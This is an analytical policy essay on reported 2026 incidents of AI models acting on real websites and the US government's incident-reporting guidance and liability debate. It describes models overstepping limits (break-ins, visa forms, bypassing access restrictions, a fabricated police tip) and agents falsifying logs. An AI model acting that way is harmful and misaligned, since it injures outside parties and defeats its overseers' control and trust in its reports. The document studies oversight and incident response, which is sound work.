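On 9 October 2026, five weeks before California sued OpenAI, Anthropic disclosed that its models had misbehaved on real websites, some of which belonged to federal, state and local agencies in the United States. Within a week, the White House had demanded immediate reports of such incidents, and three federal agencies had published advice on handling them. The federal response did not create a new legal duty for developers to report, and it left unclear how far the law would protect developers that reported incidents.

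### What the models did

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts the behaviour into four categories:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- working around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to get past the limits of a tool for fetching web pages

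The 20 visa applications sent to the State Department were sensitive forms of this kind. A model filed one in May and the other 19 in August, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026). If Anthropic had noticed the May application, it could have blocked the live site before August.

Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal impact and were much less severe than the break-ins it reported over the summer. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four of those break-ins, in which Claude models got into outside organisations' systems during hacking tests. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but the outside partner that built all four tests had made a configuration error that connected the models to the real internet.

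The October cases are milder but in one way harder to fix. A developer can correct a faulty connection more easily than it can write instructions that anticipate everything a model might do on a website it has permission to visit.

### The false tip to Philadelphia police

Anthropic had told Claude Haiku 4.5, a model it sells to businesses, to make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the model was not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, "but the instructions did not rule out form submissions".

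One of the pages described an unsolved homicide and had a form for tips. The model wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" in the area at the time, although the page contained no description of a suspect. A spam filter caught the message before it reached detectives, according to Police1's *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case* (2026). The low impact was therefore partly luck, since a detective who believed the tip could have wasted days on it or investigated an innocent person.

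Hoefer uses the episode to distinguish when an incident happens, when the developer detects it and when the developer tells those affected. For the false tip, Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) gives the dates of the incident and its detection, and CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) gives the date those affected were told.

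| Incident | When it happened | When Anthropic detected it | When Anthropic told those affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| False tip | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October |
| Visa applications | One in May, 19 in August | By early October | Early October |
| Fourth break-in | January | August | By 9 September |

The police called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic was unaware that anything had happened for the first 72 of the 81 days between the tip and the notice, but it knew for the last nine. Those nine days are hard to defend, since Anthropic could have phoned the police before completing a full report. New York's 72-hour limit, had it applied, would have expired on 1 October. California's 15-day limit would have expired on 13 October, so Anthropic would have met it.

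But neither deadline addresses the 72 days. The obvious remedy is to require developers to review their tests, for example by checking the records within a week of any test with live internet access. The Philadelphia test would have been easy to identify for review, because Anthropic knew it had sent the model to real websites.

The amount of material makes a complete search difficult. When Anthropic first searched for break-ins, it scanned about 141,000 transcripts but missed a batch that also turned out to have internet access. It found that batch in August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, the nonprofit evaluator, and the batch contained the January break-in. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, and an automated first stage flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to review.

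That search found nothing else as severe as the four break-ins. Anthropic published the result on 9 September, 19 days before it discovered the false tip. The tip does not contradict the result, because Anthropic considers it less severe than the break-ins, but it suggests that a clean result from even a very large search does not rule out incidents that outsiders would want to know about.

### Anthropic's corrective steps

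Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations and will restore it once it confirms that its monitoring measures "reliably catch behaviors like these". *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) also reports the cut-off. The company notified each government agency involved and briefed the White House. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic also changed its evaluation procedures and increased oversight.

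Cutting the connection is the right first step, because it works even if nobody understands why the models behaved as they did. But customers will use these models on the live web, and tests without it may not reveal what the models do there. Realistic copies of websites would help, although the visa applications began when a practice copy failed to load.

The cut-off also covers only evaluations, whereas Anthropic's report describes behaviour during ordinary internal use as well. Anthropic itself decides when its monitoring is good enough to reconnect. An outside check at that point would be more convincing, particularly since the company's first search for break-ins missed one.

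Anthropic did not name the organisations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. The Philadelphia police and the State Department then discussed their own cases in public. It seems sensible for the developer to tell the affected organisation everything and the public somewhat less, and then for the organisation to decide whether to say more.

### From the September accord to the October guidance

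The federal response began before Anthropic's disclosure. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that President Trump signed an accord on super intelligence with the chief executives of AI companies in September and has called it "morally binding". On 4 October he created the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Its other three leaders are Andrew Ferguson, Scott Kupor and Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary.

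The visa applications prompted the task force's first action, which was to tell developers to report rogue behaviour by their models and to remedy it immediately. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) calls this a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over the companies. *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026) reports that the task force called disclosure "not optional" and also demanded cooperation with law enforcement. The task force's leaders warned that they would not tolerate delayed notification, inadequate repairs or "a failure to take responsibility".

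It was a strange case to single out, because Anthropic had reported the applications itself and nobody had processed any of them. A developer reading the warning could conclude that the task force wanted more reports, or that reporting leads to a public reprimand.

The word "immediately" also needs interpretation. It can only mean immediately after detection, because a company cannot report what it has not noticed. On that reading, Anthropic was nine days late in the Philadelphia case, and the 72 days before detection do not count as delay.

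On 15 October the task force held its first official meeting and adopted a charter, which started a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for settling how the government should handle the technology. The task force assigned Michael to design a system through which developers would warn the government early about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and similar problems. Clayton and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, took charge of a working group on the September accord. The task force also agreed to commission a report from the President's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability". According to a White House account that Stan cites, the task force did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting.

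The demand for immediate reports came about a week before anyone was assigned to design a way to receive them. The next day, 16 October, NIST, the NSA and CISA issued ten voluntary practices for developers, which named some recipients.

### Control incidents and control near misses

Under the guidance, a control incident involves "significant uninstructed actions" by an AI agent that compromise limits its operator imposed to set the scope of the task or ensure human oversight. The limits can be explicit or implicit, and the incident can happen during development, evaluation or use.

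"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. NIST, NSA and CISA give the example of a prompt injection, in which an attacker hides commands in material the agent reads. If the agent obeys, the guidance treats its actions as instructed, so they don't count as the primary cause of a control incident. For the same reason, the jailbreak that Amazon's researchers found in Fable 5 would not qualify as a control incident. Michael's reporting system is supposed to cover jailbreaks, so its scope is wider than the guidance's.

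The definition also differs from the government's existing definition of a cybersecurity incident, which covers events that target a computer system or its information. A control incident is one that an AI system causes. An event can be both, as OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face was, but an agent could also cause a control incident without hacking anything, for example by moving machinery, contacting outsiders or transferring money without permission.

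The visa applications fit this definition well, but it is less clear whether the false tip does. Anthropic had told the model to invent tasks and perform them, and nothing in its instructions prohibited submitting a form. A company that wanted to avoid reporting could argue that the model had done as it was told. The better reading is that the word "implicit" covers this case, because an operator shouldn't have to state that an agent must not invent evidence about a killing. A legal duty would still need clearer wording to rule out the company's argument.

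A control near miss only has to present a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident, so the agent need not have misbehaved. If staff discovered that a supposedly closed test had an open internet connection for a month, but no agent had used it, that would probably be a near miss, and a useful one to report, because another developer's test might have the same fault.

It is still unclear what counts as "significant". The agencies advise each developer to set its own criteria and severity scores, and list incident severity scores as an area for future work. Until a common scale exists, two companies could give the same event very different scores. NIST also plans to update its general guidelines for responding to cybersecurity incidents, so the definitions may well change.

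### The ten practices

Hale (2026), in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents*, sets out the practices by stage.

| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Put technical limits on what agents can do; 2. Get staff and procedures ready |
| Detect | 3. Watch for unexpected behaviour; 4. Check and protect the monitoring itself |
| Respond | 5. Gather, keep and study the evidence; 6. Contain or stop the unwanted behaviour |
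| Recover | 7. Confirm and improve containment before restarting agents |
| Report | 8. Work with those affected; 9. Tell the government; 10. Inform the public |

Some of the preparation the agencies recommend would have prevented Anthropic's problems. They advise developers to give agents clear limits and, where possible, to restrict them to an approved list of network addresses, which is nearly the opposite of sending a model to random web pages. They also tell developers to expect agents to frequently find and exploit security mistakes, a realistic assumption after the summer of 2026.

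The guidance warns against relying only on AI systems to monitor other AI systems. METR's president, Chris Painter, had told Congress earlier in October that developers do almost exactly that, because there is too much data for people to read. Johnson reports that the guidance calls for senior executives to take part in decisions to pause or restart a project, after hearing about the risks. It also encourages developers to hire independent auditors. Critics complain that Anthropic and OpenAI depend on a few small research groups such as METR and Redwood Research when they could use established incident-response firms. Those firms have more experience with break-ins but probably less with models that deceive their testers, so a serious investigation could use both the firms and the research groups.

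According to Hoefer, the guidance calls for developers to preserve evidence, reconstruct what the agents did, keep logs that are hard to tamper with, find the root cause and write an after-action report. This goes well beyond the "short and plain statement" that California requires and would fill the gap that the state laws leave on preserving evidence. Tamper-resistant logs matter more here than in an ordinary investigation because some of OpenAI's agents had learned to falsify their records.

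**Affected parties.** The guidance advises developers to coordinate with the people and organisations an incident affects, and to set up a channel through which outsiders can report incidents. Such a channel helps only victims who have noticed the incident and know whose agent was responsible. The Philadelphia police had not noticed their incident, and Hugging Face did not know whom to call. Parnes (2026) argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. The criticism is fair at least in that victims cannot make a developer follow voluntary advice.

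The guidance creates channels for reporting both incidents and near misses to NIST, the NSA and CISA. As written, this is broader than any American law in force, since California's law mostly requires reports only after death, injury or enormous damage. A collection of such reports could show which failures recur, which safeguards stop them, and which behaviours look alarming in tests but rarely lead to harm. Identifying those behaviours would help answer the complaint that near-miss reports are mostly uninformative.

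Developers outside the Frontier Model Forum would rely on public reports to learn what to look for. Anthropic's four categories help them even without names or technical details. For example, any developer can search its own records for agents that used link-shortening services to get around a restriction.

### The dispute over a safe harbour

Two parts of the federal government have since responded in conflicting ways. In November, officials on the task force reportedly urged federal agencies to limit the regulatory liability of developers that report incidents. At the same time, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, was demanding documents and testimony from developers about the same kind of incident.

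The FTC began its inquiry in the summer. In mid-October, it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, CBS News reported. It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, according to Axios, it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands. The FTC is using its existing power over unfair or deceptive business practices. Anthropic has said the inquiry could lead to significant costs and to changes in how it designs its models.

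One argument for protecting reports is that a candid one can be used against the company that wrote it. Hoefer points out that such a report may set out what failed, when the company discovered it, what its engineers knew and which safeguards fell short. Other developers need this information to prevent a repeat, but regulators, prosecutors and plaintiffs also need it to prove a case. California has already used OpenAI's public disclosures in its lawsuit.

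Suppose a developer would face $100 million in penalties if a regulator learned of an incident, and the regulator has a one in ten chance of finding out without a report. Keeping quiet then costs the developer $10 million on average, while reporting costs $100 million. A company that thinks only about money will keep quiet, and it may also tell its engineers not to write a root-cause analysis that somebody could later demand.

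The government could discourage concealment by penalizing it, but it would have to raise the penalty to $1 billion per hidden incident for hiding an incident to cost as much as reporting it. That is a thousand times California's maximum for one violation, so penalties are unlikely to be enough unless hidden incidents become much easier to discover.

Full immunity would also change the calculation, because reporting would cost the company nothing. But it would remove the $10 million that gave the company a financial reason to prevent the incident. A developer could run dangerous tests with poor monitoring, report whatever went wrong and face no penalty, which would put developers that spent heavily on monitoring at a disadvantage. Full immunity would also treat a company that found an incident after ten weeks the same as one that found it in an hour.

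The FTC has another reason to object. If a company tells customers that its safeguards work when it knows they do not, the deception is a separate wrong from the incident, and a report to the task force should not excuse it. Immunity from private claims would be worse, because victims would lose their compensation so that somebody else could receive information.

### What a limited protection could cover

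The most promising compromise is to protect the report but not the conduct it describes, roughly as aviation's limited immunity does. Regulators could not use the report as evidence against the company, but they could still act on logs, complaints from victims and statements from employees. A company could not make an existing document secret by attaching it to a report.

The hard question is whether a regulator may use a protected report as a lead. If Anthropic had told the task force about the false tip and the FTC had read the report, the FTC could have demanded the transcript by date, and the protection would have done very little for Anthropic. But if the law prohibited the FTC from following any lead in a report, a company could shield an incident from investigation by reporting it first.

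Having one agency receive reports and another enforce the law avoids much of this problem. NASA receives pilots' reports, and the aviation regulator does not see who sent them. A similar office for AI would collect developers' reports and warn others about the danger, but would not pass the reports to the FTC. The FTC could still investigate anything it learned about in other ways. There are so few developers that removing names would not hide a sender for long, so the office would need a legal restriction on sharing. The task force's demand that developers cooperate with law enforcement works against this separation.

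The protection would also need conditions:

- The developer reports within a short period after detection, such as 72 hours, and tells those affected at the same time.
- The report is truthful, and the developer corrects it as it learns more.
- The developer repairs the fault and lets somebody outside the company check the repair.
- The protection does not cover deliberate wrongdoing, recklessness or a repeat of a failure that the developer had already reported and left unrepaired.
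- Victims can still claim compensation.

Under these terms, Anthropic would not have been protected over the false tip, because it took nine days to tell the police. If it had called them by 1 October, the FTC could not have used Anthropic's report. The FTC could still have asked why the instructions didn't cover forms and why nobody had checked the test for ten weeks, and it seems right for a regulator to keep those questions.

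Reports of near misses deserve stronger protection than reports of incidents. A near miss leaves no victims to compensate, and a regulator would rarely learn of one without a report, so it gives up little by promising not to use the report against the developer. The safe harbour trials that GovAI proposes could start with near misses.

The task force cannot provide any of this alone. It can urge agencies to show restraint, and an agency can announce how it intends to use its powers, but its later leaders could reverse that policy. Neither the task force nor an agency can stop a state attorney general or a private plaintiff from suing. Congress would have to pass a law to create protection that a company's lawyers could rely on.

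### The recipients' authority and independence

The federal bodies are strong on two of the four qualities that Kolt and colleagues wanted in a recipient, security and expertise, and weak on the other two. The NSA can protect secrets and understands hacking. CISA has long experience of warning companies about software flaws. CAISSI, the testing centre that wrote the guidance for NIST, can evaluate frontier models. But the guidance gives none of them power to order a developer to change a model or hand over its logs. The FTC can compel evidence, but it looks for violations of consumer law and has no particular expertise in why an agent ignored its instructions.

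Michael's system would put the main channel for reports under a senior defence official. The Defense Department is used to handling sensitive warnings and would have a strong interest in a model that could attack military networks. It also buys AI from some of the developers, so it might hear about faults in products it wants to use. This could make it read reports more critically or more reluctantly. A civilian recipient would be a more natural place to send a report about a false police tip.

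Concern about whether CAISSI would stay independent grew in November. The centre is an independent division of the Commerce Department, but PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) carried an Associated Press report, based on the news agency's sources, that its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

An innocent explanation is that the White House coordinates AI policy, and a direct line to the people who test models could get an urgent warning to someone with the authority to act. Delay has been a problem in several of these cases.

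The line is informal, which is a problem because CAISSI's findings can affect whether a company releases a model, and the companies compete for the administration's favour as well as for customers. If the White House asked the centre to soften a finding about one company or to examine another more closely, there might be no record of the request. Even if that never happened, a developer might suspect it and report less. The Associated Press report does not establish that anyone has changed a technical conclusion.

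Some fairly simple measures would make interference easier to detect, though they would not make CAISSI independent of the President. The centre could put its findings in writing before discussing them with the White House, record any requests to change them, and send the same findings to the relevant committees in Congress.

### What is binding

| Measure | Legal force |
|---|---|
| September accord | "Morally binding", in Trump's words |
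| Task force's demand for immediate disclosure | A political demand, with no reporting statute behind it |
| Michael's reporting system | Voluntary unless Congress or an existing law supports it |
| Ten key practices | Voluntary |
| Task force officials' request for limited liability | A recommendation to agencies |
| FTC's demands for documents and testimony | Compulsory, though a company can challenge them in court |

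Congress has not passed a law requiring these reports, and the task force cannot create a legal duty for private companies by calling disclosure "not optional". Developers still have good reasons to comply. In June, the administration used export controls to take a model off the market within hours, and few companies would want to risk it doing so again. Companies that do report must be truthful, because knowingly giving federal officials false information about something important is a crime.

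The binding duties to report incidents come mainly from California and the European Union, and New York and Illinois will follow in January. The false tip would probably not have met California's definition of a critical safety incident, because it caused no death, injury or large loss and did not involve deceiving Anthropic.

Voluntary guidance can gain some legal weight over time. A court deciding whether a developer was careless may consider what three federal agencies had advised, and a company that ignored the advice would have to explain why. If California judged the guidance strict enough, it could also let developers follow it instead of the state's own reporting rules, and the guidance would then be binding on those that chose it.
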